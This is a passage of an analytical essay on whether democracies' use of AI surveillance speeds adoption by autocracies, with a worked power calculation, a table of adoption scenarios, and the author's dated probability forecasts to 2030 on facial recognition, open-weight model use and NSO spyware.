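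The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026) argues that activists need these models to fight authoritarianism. An activist can run one without trusting a company that might hand over records to a government. But a ministry can download the same model, and only the ministry has the phone company's records and the street cameras to use it on. Withholding open-weight models would do little to stop well-equipped states, which can obtain or develop others, and it could deprive activists of one of the few tools they can control. Open models could have a larger effect on repression in the weakest states, which have recordings but few engineers.

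### How large an effect would have to be

Suppose 50 autocracies do not yet have live facial recognition and that each has an 8 per cent chance of adopting it in any year. The expected number of adopters after five years is 50 × (1 − 0.92⁵), or about 17. The table compares this with the number expected if adoption by democracies made autocracies adopt faster.

| Effect of democracies | Yearly chance | Expected adopters after five years |
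|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 17.0 |
| 10% faster | 8.8% | 18.5 |
| 50% faster | 12.0% | 23.6 |

Even if democracies had no influence, chance would put the number of adopters anywhere between about 11 and 23 in 19 out of 20 cases. An effect of 10 per cent would add one or two countries, too few to distinguish from chance. An effect of 50 per cent, about as large as that of two linked adopters in the earlier example of the adoption model, would just reach the edge of what chance could produce.

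A researcher would need more than 1,100 autocracies for a 10 per cent effect to stand out from chance by two standard deviations, and the world has about 90. Waiting would not help, because in this example the gap between the two paths peaks at fewer than two countries after about 11 years, then shrinks as the last states adopt.

These calculations assume that a researcher knows the 8 per cent rate exactly and records every adoption. But nobody knows what the rate would have been without democracies, and a new database could easily miss or wrongly include more countries than a 10 per cent effect would add. Researchers would do better to study repeated contracts, which are far more numerous than first adoptions, or to trace individual decisions through documents.

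### Forecasts to 2030

These probabilities are the author's own judgements. Adoption by democracies has about a 25 per cent chance of making autocracies adopt AI cameras at least 10 per cent faster, and a 5 per cent chance of making them adopt at least 50 per cent faster. The chances are higher for spyware, at 45 and 15 per cent, because a few vendors serve both kinds of government and each large customer matters more. Nobody is likely to measure these effects directly by 2030, so the table lists events that people will be able to check.

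| Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Anybody who repeats the 2022 Carnegie count by the same rules finds AI surveillance in at least 60 countries that V-Dem classes as autocracies | 31 December 2030 | 80%, if there is a repeat |
| A peer-reviewed journal publishes a statistically significant estimate that adoption by democracies makes autocracies at least 10% more likely each year to adopt AI cameras, after controls for price and Chinese supply | 31 December 2030 | 10% |
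| A court in India, Kenya, Uganda or Zambia upholds police facial recognition in a judgment that cites the English ruling in the Metropolitan Police's favour | 31 December 2030 | 25% |
| Published files, contracts or investigations show agencies in at least three autocracies other than China using open-weight models on their own computers to monitor residents | 31 December 2030 | 75% |
| The United States takes NSO off its trade blacklist | 20 January 2029 | 30% |

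The Carnegie forecast starts from the 45 autocracies that had adopted AI surveillance in the 2022 figures. If 8 per cent of the remaining autocracies, initially 44, adopted it each year, the total would reach about 66 by 2030, so the threshold of 60 allows for a slower pace. Democracies that already have the cameras would also raise the count if they became autocracies. The main risk to the forecast is that a stricter researcher would exclude ordinary cameras that the index counted as AI. Domestic demand and Chinese supply could produce the whole increase, so a correct forecast would not be evidence that adoption by democracies speeds adoption by autocracies.

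A convincing statistical study is unlikely because small effects are hard to detect and no public dataset records the date, price and financing of enough contracts. However, researchers can start from the dated deals of Beraja and colleagues, and journals prefer positive findings, both of which raise the probability. A study that found a large effect and passed Egami's test for shared causes would raise the forecast for cameras from 25 per cent to well over half.

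Courts offer the best chance of observing legitimization, and India's Supreme Court already has a petition before it about facial recognition at protests. But the judges there can decide the question on Indian constitutional law alone, cases often take years, and some courts may rule against the police. The British ruling could also become less useful once the Home Office's promised statute replaces the rules under which the case arose.

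Open-weight models are already being run locally, which costs little and needs no seller's permission. The forecast is for published proof of this use, because developers usually cannot see who is running their open-weight models. Proof will probably come from leaks, tenders and mistakes like that of the operator who asked Claude for help. Given how often hackers and researchers have exposed spyware customers, published proof for three countries within four years seems likely.

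NSO has spent heavily on lobbying and has an ally of the president as its chairman, but American officials said in 2025 that the administration would not delist it, and it was still on the list in June 2026. If the United States removes the company by the deadline, the author estimates a 60 per cent chance that NSO will report customers in more than 31 countries, its 2023 figure, by the end of 2030. Israel's shorter list of permitted countries and competition from other vendors could hold the number down. A rise would be moderate evidence that American disapproval had been limiting sales. To tell whether autocracies were among the new customers, investigators would still have to find Pegasus on someone's phone.
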